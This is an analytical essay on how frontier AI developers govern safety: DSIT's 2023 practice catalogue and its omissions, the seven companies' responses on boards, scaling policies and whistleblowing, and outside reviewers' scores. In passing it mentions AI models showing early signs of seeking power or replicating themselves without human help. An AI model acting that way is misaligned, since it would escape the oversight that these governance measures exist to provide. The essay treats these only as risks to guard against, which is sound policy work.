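In December 2022 Schuett had published a more detailed proposal. It adapted the three lines of defence model, whose lines are the builders, the risk specialists and the internal auditors. The model's origins are obscure, but a 2003 report by the UK's Financial Services Authority was probably one of the first to mention it explicitly. Bank supervisors began recommending it after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted it,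 as did 96% of those at financial institutions.

Schuett wrote that large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet already had internal auditors, but that these auditors often neglected the risks AI poses to society, so the companies needed to add AI to the auditors' work. Research companies such as OpenAI usually had no internal audit team and would have to create one, or at least give the job to one person. In the later survey, Schuett and his colleagues wrote that the leading AI developers, among whom they counted Microsoft and Meta, did not seem to have internal audit, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. It would be more accurate to say that the larger companies had internal auditors who did not concentrate on AI's risks to society.

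The case for internal audit is strongest where a practice is sound as written but fails in use. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and may play down a result that would delay them. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety policy. An outside auditor could do some of this, but would know less about the company, might not see sensitive research, and would usually visit only occasionally. Schuett recommended using both.

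He also suggested that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead, who wants to release it, threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Telling the auditors would be safer for the engineer because they do not work for management.

The model has serious critics. Some object that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, since each group may rely on the others, and some find the model slow and expensive. In other industries, people often complain that internal auditors arrive too late or side with the managers they are supposed to check. The model also failed to prevent various corporate scandals, though Schuett treated this as weak evidence against it because the companies may have applied it badly. He also regarded its popularity as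 weak evidence in its favour, since companies may keep using it out of habit.

### Were the omissions reasonable?

DSIT included other untested ideas in the catalogue, which it described as a snapshot of promising ideas, so a lack of testing at AI companies seems a weak reason to leave these practices out. For example, it suggested exploring watermarks that survive attempts to remove them, while admitting that every known technique for identifying AI-generated material could be evaded. The evidence for the three lines of defence was thin even in banking, but waiting for better evidence might not have helped much. Schuett noted that nobody can realistically run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and that companies apply the model too differently for easy comparison.

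Proportionality is a better argument, since internal audit does add work. According to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company with a yearly audit would release about three between audits. Auditors also need access to sensitive information, and each person given access makes a leak more likely, so safety and security conflict here too. Gomez and colleagues suggested limiting what each auditor can see and for how long, and having an internal head of audit oversee the work and bring in outside specialists.

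However, DSIT invoked proportionality mainly to spare companies doing lower-risk work, and it wrote the catalogue for a handful of the most advanced developers. Gomez and colleagues also rated audits of governance, which examine who decides what and how concerns reach the board, as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of models. Committees and reporting lines change slowly, and auditors already know how to examine them. Companies with the budget to train frontier models can afford governance audits.

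DSIT's remaining defence is that it was listing optional measures and acknowledged that there were valuable ones it had not considered. Companies could still appoint a chief risk officer. But this is also a good reason to have made the list longer, because a company loses nothing by declining an optional measure. DSIT also intended the catalogue to help readers judge the companies' policies. A reader who relied on it would not have known to ask whether a company had internal auditors or what happened to employees who objected to a release.

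The catalogue's most serious omission is probably whistleblower protection, because so much else in it depends on companies reporting their own failures. If managers decide not to tell the government about a near-miss, only their employees are likely to know. Protecting those employees would require little and need not weaken security. A company could let staff take a concern to an internal auditor or a named official who is cleared to hear it, and the information would stay secret from everyone else.

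Leaving out pay and the measurement of culture is easier to defend. A bonus for having few safety incidents could encourage people to hide them, and there is little sign that experts were asking for one. Staff who fill in a survey about culture may guess which answers management wants. The nuclear industry measures safety culture despite such problems, and the IAEA's *Safety and security culture* describes both independent assessments and a method for organisations to assess themselves.

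The UK government has also accepted that organisations can measure security culture. Its National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), whose guidance DSIT cited repeatedly in the catalogue, offers a free tool to do this. NPSA's *What is the Security Culture Tool?* describes surveys of how often staff follow particular security behaviours, how well they understand the threats, and how well they think their organisation manages security. WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority Releases Guidance on Fostering a Security Culture* (2025) reported the tool as new in June 2025, so DSIT may not have been able to cite it in its present form in 2023. But an equivalent for safety could be quite simple. Organisations might ask staff whether they have kept quiet about a risk in the past year, and why.

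Internal audit is the omission that looks worst in hindsight. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that developers were commissioning outside tests of their models and obtaining security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance as a whole or compliance with safety frameworks. By then the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required the companies that had signed it to make somebody responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets companies decide whether to give this job to an internal audit team.

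## What seven companies said about their own governance

Of the seven companies, only Anthropic described a role for its board of directors in decisions about frontier safety. OpenAI and Microsoft reported a joint board that had to approve certain releases. Google DeepMind described a council that made recommendations, and Inflection described a safety team that could block a launch. Amazon and Meta did not say who decides whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. These gaps exist partly because the UK government's September letter left out most of the governance arrangements it suggested in the catalogue a month later.

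### The questions in the letter

Amazon printed its answers beneath the UK government's questions, so its response is also a good record of what the government asked in its letter. On responsible capability scaling, DSIT asked for "any draft or enacted policy documents" on how the company makes decisions about developing and deploying increasingly capable systems. It wanted these to include the conditions under which the company would consider it unsafe to continue, or would disclose a risk, for example to governments. On vulnerabilities and misuse, DSIT asked about "technical and governance processes (including response times)" for handling problems after release.

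Assuming Amazon copied the questions in full, DSIT did not ask what the board of directors does, which individual is accountable, how staff can raise concerns, or who outside the company checks that it follows its policy. Governance is also not one of the nine areas in the UK government's index of the responses. So if a company did not mention its directors, that is only weak evidence that they had no role. It is more telling if a company did not explain when it would stop, because DSIT asked about that directly.

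Anthropic's answer to the scaling question, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, is mostly a summary of the Responsible Scaling Policy it had published on 19 September 2023. The answer contains little on governance, so it makes sense to treat the policy as part of it. In this first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help. Anthropic committed to certain security measures before training an ASL-3 model and to further safeguards before deploying one.

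Microsoft asked people to read its response together with OpenAI's, because OpenAI develops the frontier models that Microsoft builds into its products. Meta (2023) relied heavily on the July commitments to the White House and used nearly the same sentence about them in four of its nine sections.

### Who decides

| Company | Body | Members | Power | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board of directors | Not given | Approves changes to the scaling policy | Before any change, including some that must precede a return to training |
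| OpenAI | Deployment Safety Board, joint with Microsoft | Not given | Approves deployments | When a model exceeds a capability threshold |
| Microsoft | The same joint board | Not given | Reviews models | When a model reaches a capability threshold |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Council | Two senior executives as co-chairs; other leaders; research, engineering and policy teams | Unclear | When "difficult questions" arise |
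| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | A rotating set of senior leaders | Recommends | During development and before deployment |
| Amazon | None given, apart from security reviewers | Not given | Significant security risks prevent a launch | Before a new product or significant feature |
| Meta | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| Inflection | In-house safety team | Not given | Can bar or delay a launch | Before every launch |

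Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had the clearest power of any committee in the responses. According to OpenAI, it "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The companies set up its processes in 2021, before any government asked for them. Microsoft explained that when a model reached an agreed capability threshold, the two companies' teams prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed its risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as part of a finished product, with the product's own safeguards in place.

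A joint board has the advantage that a company wanting to release a model has to persuade people who do not work for it. But Microsoft and OpenAI stood to earn money from the same models, so neither was a disinterested judge of the other. The companies did not disclose who sat on the board, how many votes each side had, what happened if they disagreed, or what the thresholds were. OpenAI wrote that the board approves deployments, whereas Microsoft mentioned only reviews and did not say whether the board could refuse.

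OpenAI called GPT-4 the board's "first eligible deployment". ChatGPT, which brought frontier AI to public attention, came out in November 2022 on an earlier model, so its release apparently did not need the board's approval. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both statements can be true if the other models came after GPT-4.

OpenAI stated that the board dealt with deployment and not with earlier steps, such as whether to train a model of a certain scale. Some models may be dangerous even before deployment, because thieves could steal them or employees could misuse them. The board could object to such a model only after the danger had begun.

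Google DeepMind's review process covered development as well as deployment. A team called Responsible Development and Innovation first worked out with researchers whether a proposed model or model update might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team and the model's developers wrote a standard assessment of its risks, benefits and planned safeguards, which they revised at various stages. The Responsibility and Safety Council used the assessment and the test results to recommend, but not decide, whether work should proceed and on what conditions. Its members were senior leaders from different teams and functions, and it had been meeting regularly for more than five years.

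Google DeepMind did not explain who received the council's recommendations or how often they were rejected. The difference between recommending and approving may make little difference to decisions, because executives may almost always follow a recommendation from senior colleagues, and a committee with a formal veto may never use it. It matters more for accountability. If a model caused harm after the council had recommended its release, the council and the person who made the final decision could each hold the other responsible. Rotating the council's members probably helps more leaders learn to examine risks, but the members who considered a model may have left by the time anyone asks about it.

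At Google, a central team also carried out ethical reviews of new technologies before launch, and a Responsible AI Council of senior executives assessed novel and high-risk issues. Google DeepMind did not say whether either body could overrule its own council. Google DeepMind researchers who wanted training data had to send a request to a dedicated data team. That team started a review with input from ethics, security, commercial and legal staff, and brought in the data only after approval.

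Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The company wrote that the council brought leaders and teams together to "confront difficult questions" and ensure consistency. The council sounds more like a place to settle hard cases than a step that every model must pass, though the description is too vague to be sure. People this senior can stop a launch, but Scott was also executive vice president of AI, so he would sometimes have been judging projects from his own side of the company.

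Inflection gave the most power to specialists. Its safety team tested each model before launch, and the company would not release a model that failed its standards. The team was "not beholden to a product or technical team" and could delay a launch or scrap a feature even if the decision was unpopular. If this was accurate, Inflection had given its safety staff a veto, which is more than DSIT suggested to any company. But Inflection did not say whether the chief executive could overrule them, and gave no example of a launch they had delayed. Its listed standards covered harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct, and explicit content. It was still expanding its tests for biological and other catastrophic risks, so the veto probably worked better for the ordinary problems of a chatbot than for frontier risks.

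Amazon had an equally strict rule, but only for security. It told the UK government that it tests new products and significant features for weaknesses, and that all significant security risks "must be mitigated before services are allowed to launch". It described no equivalent rule for a model that is secure but dangerous, such as one that helps a customer build a weapon.

Meta's hardest decision to reverse was whether to publish a model's weights. It wrote that not every model is suitable for an open licence, but did not say who decides which ones are, or on what grounds. It did describe a standard privacy review for the data used to train Llama 2, which it had released that summer.

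### When a company would stop

When the UK government announced the responses, it described responsible capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action". This somewhat overstated the companies' progress. Anthropic had a policy in force, OpenAI was writing one, and Google DeepMind was exploring what one might contain. Microsoft had thresholds that triggered a review, but it did not specify what result would prevent a release.

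Anthropic promised to test for the next level of danger whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch other improvements. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic also tried to set its test thresholds low enough that a model at the threshold would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the next level of danger. A model just below the threshold in one test would be tested again after fourfold growth, so Anthropic should catch it in time, and training could continue by a further factor of 1.5 during the tests. The factor of six is the weak point, because nobody knew how to measure the distance to a capability that no model yet had. Anthropic acknowledged that designing such tests was a new area of research.

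If a model crossed a threshold and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. There were then three possibilities:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would design new tests and update its policy before training resumed.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
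- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. A group including the chief executive and the chief information security officer would consider whether to delete them.

If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than tests had indicated, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

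Larch, the invented company, kept training while its managers argued about whether a test was faulty. Anthropic's policy would have required Larch to pause training before debating the test. If Anthropic concludes that a test was too cautious, its board must approve a change to the policy before training can resume. However, Anthropic did not specify who judges whether a test was too cautious, which is what Larch's managers disagreed about.

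Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keeping existing models available to its partners during one. Its contracts had to require distributors to follow the same or similar safety measures. This would affect Amazon, which sold access to Claude through its Bedrock service. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible.

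Google DeepMind said which practices it already used and which it was still exploring. Google's AI Principles already ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This sets a condition for stopping, but leaves the company to judge at the time whether that condition is met.

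Google DeepMind was exploring a more definite system. Before training, staff would assign a model to a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, they would watch whether it was doing much better than predicted. Afterwards, the model would receive the safeguards for its category, and anyone who wanted to relax them would have to go to an expert committee. This is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want fewer safeguards. Google DeepMind had not yet said who would sit on the committee or whether the committee could stop a project. It also thought the models of the day were unlikely to need such methods.

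Amazon told the UK government that measuring the capabilities of frontier models was an evolving science. It judged that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond a baseline such as access to the internet. It argued that no one could measure capabilities objectively until scientists agreed on what a capability is, better understood how capabilities relate to risk, and found ways to provably constrain what a model does. These are real difficulties, but Anthropic faced them too and still wrote down what it would do. Amazon did not explain how it would treat a future model that exceeded the baseline. Meta's section on scaling likewise contains no condition under which the company would stop.

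DSIT had also asked twice about response times. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Inflection all described ways to report flaws or misuse, but none gave a time limit for dealing with a report. Anthropic's policy gave, as an example of a limit for future ASL-3 models, half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. That would be hard to apply because a company can only guess how long the harm would take to occur.

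### Boards and named individuals

The table below covers the arrangements that the letter had not asked about.

| Company | Board of directors | Individuals | Staff concerns | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approves policy changes; receives test results and quarterly reports | Responsible Scaling Officer, unnamed | Anonymous reporting, planned for ASL-3 | Trust consulted on policy changes; outside testing of models |
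| OpenAI | Not mentioned | Leaders of two safety teams | Not mentioned | Outside testing of models; security audits |
| Microsoft | Not mentioned | Two council co-chairs; unnamed vice presidents | Not mentioned | Joint board with OpenAI; outside testing where appropriate |
| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned | Outside testing of models; expert advice |
| Amazon | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned | Outside testing of models and security |
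| Meta | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned | Outside testing of models; advisers on young people's safety |
| Inflection | Not mentioned | Chief executive, for training data only | Not mentioned | Outside testing of models |

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that its board had formally approved the policy. It had therefore followed DSIT's suggestion on board sign-off more than five weeks before the catalogue came out. The board also had to approve every change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had to publish each change before putting it into effect. This partly meets METR's request that policy changes be neither rushed nor opaque. But the directors could go ahead even if the trust objected, and there was no minimum period between publishing a change and applying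 it. Anthropic has since replaced this version several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

The directors would also receive the information they needed to use this power. Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with the board and the trust. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to both every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies, and would report substantial failures sooner.

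The officer is the closest match in the responses to DSIT's named accountability, though not a very close one. Anthropic made one person responsible for ensuring that the company carried out its commitments, but did not say who would answer for a decision to train or release a model. It also didn't say who the officer reported to day to day, or whether they could hold another job at the company. An officer who also ran part of Anthropic's research would sometimes have to report deficiencies in their own work.

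Microsoft used the word "accountable" more freely. Accountable leaders took part in its Responsible AI Council, and each product group worked with an accountable corporate vice president for responsible AI. Employees presumably know who their vice president is, so this could well amount to named accountability inside the company. But an outsider cannot tell what decisions these people were accountable for, or what would happen if they made a bad one.

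In its response, OpenAI named Aleksander Madry as the leader of Preparedness, its new team on catastrophic risks. It also named Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as co-leaders of a team on controlling future systems much smarter than people. All three led research or assessment teams, and OpenAI did not make any of them accountable for a release. OpenAI did not mention its directors, although the board of a non-profit controlled the company.

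At Inflection, the chief executive and the legal team reviewed all training data, which the company described as the highest level of executive consideration. This clearly assigns responsibility, but for a decision that mostly raises legal and ethical issues. Inflection did not give the chief executive any specific duty in releasing a model.

### Employees who object

Only Anthropic mentioned a channel for employees to report that the company was breaking its own safety policy, and that channel did not yet exist. Anthropic promised a non-compliance reporting policy, with anonymous feedback and "an appropriate reporting chain", as part of reaching ASL-3. This timing is a weakness because Anthropic was already committed at ASL-2 to testing its models for signs of ASL-3. An employee who believed that the company was making those tests too easy, to avoid the stricter rules of ASL-3, would need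 an anonymous channel while the company was still at ASL-2. Anthropic also did not promise to protect employees from retaliation if their identity came out.

The companies offered much more to outsiders who found flaws, an area DSIT had asked about. OpenAI paid between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2023) had launched a programme in October with rewards of up to $15,000 for flaws in its AI products, and Inflection was running a small pilot. Outsiders could look up where to report a security flaw in OpenAI's software and how much they might be paid, but the company's response gave no similar guidance to employees who thought a safety test was inadequate.

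The companies said equally little about culture. Amazon told the UK government that it fosters "a culture that makes security a shared responsibility" for everyone who develops and deploys its services, and cited a rule that no engineer can add code until another engineer has inspected it. Google DeepMind mentioned staff training on safety, security and Google's AI Principles. Inflection came closest to describing a safety culture when it wrote that the industry should test repeatedly before launch instead of launching products first and improving them later. None of the three described how managers treat someone who argues against a release, and the letter didn't cover this either.

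### Independent testers and outside checks

Several companies came closer to DSIT's suggestion that they separate roles within risk management. Microsoft described its AI Red Team as independent of the teams that build products. Google DeepMind had internal teams that tested models with held-out evaluations, which the company keeps from developers so that they cannot tune a model to pass. The results went to the company's governance bodies as well as to outsiders. Withholding tests from developers is a simple way to make the results more trustworthy, even when everyone involved works for the same company. The companies probably had more to report here because red teaming was among their July commitments.

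All seven also used outside testers. The Alignment Research Center tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon hired outside firms to look for security weaknesses. Meta submitted its model to a public event in Las Vegas where more than 2,500 hackers attacked AI systems. It also consulted two councils of independent experts on child and online safety, though they advised on young people's use of its products. OpenAI and Amazon also reported independent assessments of their security.

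But these outsiders examined models and computer systems. No company reported that outsiders checked whether it followed its own safety policy, which was what DSIT meant by verification. Anthropic's trust could have done some of this checking, since it received the quarterly reports. But Anthropic's own staff wrote those reports, and the policy gave the trust no right to inspect anything. In its 2023 response, Microsoft repeated a promise to publish a yearly transparency report on how its governance systems worked. This would match DSIT's suggestion of a yearly description of internal governance, but Microsoft would be reporting on itself.

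Some companies expected outside verification to come from institutions that did not exist yet. Microsoft supported an international licensing system for highly capable models. Google DeepMind thought a system of assurance and certification would have to develop, and welcomed government help in starting one. Inflection wanted an international panel on AI safety, modelled on the one for climate change, to produce objective data on safety practices. These proposals might be worthwhile, but in the meantime all three companies could have hired an auditor to check their existing procedures.

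### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In its most specific promise, OpenAI wrote that it planned to "dedicate 20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023" to the work of its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to keep systems much smarter than people aligned with human intent. AI companies rarely have enough computing power, so a safety team without a guaranteed share has to compete for it with teams whose products bring in money, and managers may prefer the products. A fixed share is a form of governance because it sets aside computing power for safety work in advance.

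The wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, however. The 20% applies only to compute secured by June 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power increased fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the total. "Secured" might cover only chips already in use, or also chips on order. The pledge might give the team a fifth of those chips throughout the four years, or a fixed total of computing work that OpenAI could provide mostly in the final year. OpenAI did not put anyone in charge of providing the compute or promise to report on progress. Outsiders would also have needed to know how much compute it had secured by the June date to check whether it had kept its word.

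### A policy that changed its name

OpenAI's answer on internal governance mainly described a document it had not yet written. The document would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, a range of protective actions, and "a governance structure for accountability and oversight" across the development process. That is close to what DSIT wanted, but OpenAI gave little detail. DSIT's letter had invited companies to share drafts, and OpenAI did not include one in its published response.

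In October 2023, OpenAI called its planned document the Risk-Informed Development Policy in the post that accompanied its response. On 31 October, So8res quoted a sentence from the response in which OpenAI said it referred to "a Risk-Informed Development Policy rather than a Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. The copy of the response in the AGORA archive has the same sentence but uses the name Preparedness Framework for the document.

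OpenAI (2023) published the first version of a policy with that name on 18 December 2023, so it must have edited its response to the UK government after 31 October, most likely when it adopted the new name. AGORA still dates the text to 26 October. Its copy does not mention the change, although the archive warns that it may omit footnotes.

There is no sign that OpenAI changed the substance. The archived text still describes the framework in the future tense, and a passage on alignment matches the version quoted in Soares's October post. But someone reading only the archived copy could easily conclude that the Preparedness Framework already existed when the UK government published the responses. The two copies of Microsoft's response also use different names for OpenAI's policy. The official version has "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy", while AGORA's copy has "Responsible Development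 Policy", which could be a slip or an earlier working title.

OpenAI's December document supplied some of the details it had omitted in October. The chief executive would make day-to-day decisions and the board would be kept informed, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). A later version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, gave a board committee oversight of these decisions.

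## How outside reviewers scored the companies' answers

Within four days of the catalogue's release, a group of academics and other specialists scored six of the seven responses against it. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%. Internal accountability made up only 2.4% of the marks, so a company with none could still have scored very well. Later reviewers gave governance more weight or examined it more closely, but not all of them defined it the same way.

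### The Leverhulme Centre's rapid review

The review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit. It covered the six companies that had published responses on 27 October, which left out Inflection, and compared each response with all 42 practices. A company got 2 points if its policy met a practice, 1 if it "maybe" met it, and 0 if it did not, so the maximum was 84. The 15 scorers, who included the nine authors, had backgrounds ranging from AI regulation and forecasting to the security of language models. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score.

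The points and grades in the table follow from the published percentages and the reviewers' grade bands, which ran from A (90% or more) to F (below 50%).

| Company | Score | Points | Grade | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Capability scaling | Data input controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Reviews of requests for training data | Capability scaling |
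| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Research on risks | Security of model weights; misuse |

Anthropic was ahead mainly because it had already published a scaling policy. The reviewers could not tell whether OpenAI would set risk thresholds in advance, attach extra safeguards to each one, or prepare to pause. OpenAI's unfinished policy also lowered Microsoft's score in the same section, because Microsoft only referred to it.

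Some of the lost points may reflect how a company wrote its answer more than what it did. The reviewers thought Anthropic did badly on data controls because it had misread a question about training data as one about its users' data. It may have had better controls than it described. Amazon's response was short, and the reviewers marked it down for leaving out risk management and model cards, which are summaries of a model's abilities and limits.

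No company met the practice on preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly. This matters for governance because that practice contains DSIT's advice on who may approve a withdrawal. No company met the practice on letting outsiders examine training data. All six met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that DSIT had worded it too broadly.

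### Two points for accountability

DSIT had put internal accountability, risk governance and external verification into a single practice. That practice was worth 2 of the 84 points, or 2.4%, so a company with none of the three could still have received an A. The whole scaling section, with seven practices, was worth 16.7%.

A scale of 0 to 2 also leaves little room for differences between answers. Suppose one company's board approves its policy and a named executive is responsible for each release, but no outsider checks anything. Another writes only that it takes accountability seriously and is considering an audit. A scorer might reasonably give both 1 point.

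The reviewers put their marks for each practice in a public spreadsheet, where readers could enter different marks and see how the totals changed. In their written comments, they did not discuss who was accountable at any company, even at Anthropic, whose board had to approve changes to its scaling policy. A different mark on this practice could have changed the order, since Google DeepMind and Microsoft finished only one point ahead of OpenAI.

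The percentages are also easy to misread. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues summed up their result as "no company is meeting more than 82% of best practices", but 82% was Anthropic's share of the points. Its 69 points could have come from 34 practices met, 1 maybe met and 7 missed, or from 27 met and 15 maybe met, so it clearly met between 64% and 81% of the practices. Meta's range is much wider, since a company can earn many points from "maybe" and its 40 points could reflect anything from 1 to 20 practices clearly met. A "maybe" could mean either that the company did half of what DSIT suggested or that its text was too vague to judge.

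The reviewers described the catalogue as "best practice" in their title and wrote in their introduction that the companies "should be following" its 42 practices. But DSIT had said that it was not suggesting any particular combination of them, so a low score is not necessarily a failure. The decision to compare the companies was easier to justify, since DSIT had published the list partly so that others could "understand, interpret and compare" the companies' policies.

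Meta lost most of its points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse. It had chosen to publish the weights of its models, and DSIT acknowledged that many of its methods for preventing misuse are unavailable to a company that does this. Publishing the weights may well have been the wrong choice, but it was a single choice, and under this method Meta lost points for it on several practices.

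### A closer look at Anthropic's policy

In March 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a narrower and more detailed study. Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with the catalogue's section on scaling, and gave no numerical scores. They chose Anthropic because its policy was the first of its kind and was concrete enough for other companies to learn from.

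They assessed the policy only against the eight requests, out of 27 in that section, that at least two of the four researchers had picked as essential:

- rigorous processes for assessing risk;
- monitoring during development and after deployment;
- risk thresholds that trigger particular actions;
- thresholds specific enough to test;
- a commitment to proceed only with the agreed safeguards in place;
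- informing government when a model meets a threshold;
- preparing to pause;
- external verification.

The researchers discussed the two requests on thresholds together, which is why their summary mentions seven. The list did not include board sign-off or named accountability, so they did not credit Anthropic for the roles it had given its board and its Responsible Scaling Officer, or test how well those roles would work. These were among the most developed governance arrangements in any of the responses.

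External verification was on the list, and the researchers found the policy weak on this point. Anthropic mentioned outside audits of its safety measures only for ASL-4, the highest level it had sketched. At that level, models might be the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. At ASL-3, outside experts would help design the misuse tests, but Anthropic did not commit to having auditors verify the results.

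The researchers wanted audits to begin at ASL-3, because a model at that level would already substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They compared the audits to aviation inspections, in which manufacturers inspect their suppliers and governments inspect the manufacturers. They blamed failures in these inspections for the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane. The example supports their argument for outside checks where lives are at stake, but it also shows that such checks can fail.

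Another weakness of Anthropic's timing is that the company's own tests would determine when a model had reached ASL-4, and so when auditors would come in. If those tests missed a dangerous capability, the audit that might have caught the mistake would not take place. Starting audits at ASL-3 would reduce this problem but not remove it, because Anthropic would still decide alone whether a model had reached ASL-3.

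Auditors also need something definite to check. Anthropic described its ASL-3 threshold for misuse as a substantial increase in risk, and the researchers pointed out that experts could easily disagree about what that meant. They suggested borrowing figures from other industries. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum risk regulators have been willing to accept ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive set the highest of these limits in 1991 and later reduced it tenfold.

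Anthropic's tentative threshold for ASL-4 was probably much higher than the risks regulators had accepted. The researchers took it to mean that AI would reach the threshold when it added as much risk of catastrophic misuse in a given field as already existed without AI. For biological weapons, they cited Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate that the existing risk of a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths was above 1% a year. On that estimate, AI would have to add at least 100 times the risk that the most tolerant regulator had accepted. A less scrupulous company could also choose a high estimate of the existing risk to postpone the stricter rules. The researchers called their own figures tentative, and nobody could easily confirm that a model's risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year. But a fixed number would at least stop a company from moving its threshold by choosing a different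 study.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for planning to consult governments only in an extreme emergency, and only about loosening its own restrictions. They thought the company should tell governments about risks at ASL-3 or ASL-4, well before a catastrophe was imminent.

### Written answers and actual conduct

Nate Soares had a more basic objection to judging companies by what they write. His post on the companies' responses appeared on the same day as the Leverhulme review and includes comments by Matthew Gray, who had read the responses more closely. Both ranked the companies by how good their policies were, whereas the Leverhulme reviewers scored only how well the policies matched the catalogue.

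| Company | Leverhulme review | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | Joint 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The reviewers disagreed mainly over OpenAI. The Leverhulme reviewers took points off because the company's scaling policy was unfinished. Gray gave it credit for admitting that current methods of aligning AI will not work on systems much smarter than people, and for committing to a plan that others could later judge. He still thought the plan to solve the problem in four years was wildly unrealistic.

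Soares would have given all six companies an F, because he thought any progress towards AI smarter than people carried an unacceptable risk. He also ranked them. In a draft, after what he described as a skim, he placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind. Gray persuaded him to swap the two by pointing out that Google DeepMind had mentioned bioweapons, while Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophic risks at all.

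Soares said that the companies' "actual behavior on the ground" and its consequences are what matter, and he thought written answers were a poor guide to either. Gray added that such answers contain little to evaluate unless a company disputes the questions or says something plainly foolish. His example was the companies' different maximum rewards for reporting flaws, which are easy to score but reveal almost nothing about safety. He concluded that a meaningful evaluation would have to look at the companies' track records and other statements.

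Soares wanted governments to set up a panel of independent actuaries, the specialists who estimate risks for insurers. They would estimate how much danger each company imposes on the public, leaving aside the benefits of its products. This would go further than the verification DSIT had suggested, which would check whether a company follows its own policy, because a company could follow a weak policy and still be dangerous. But actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and there are none for the kind of disaster Soares had in mind, so their estimates would depend heavily on judgement.

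Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit* (2023), was much more positive about the written policies. He called their publication "an excellent development", because outsiders could now examine them, see how responsible each company was being, and press for improvements or government action. This is a good but partial reply to Soares. People can only accuse a company of breaking a commitment if they know what it committed to, and the comparison showed that only one of the six had a finished scaling policy. But his argument doesn't answer Gray's point that readers can't tell from the policies alone which companies will follow them.

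### Governance grades in the AI Safety Index

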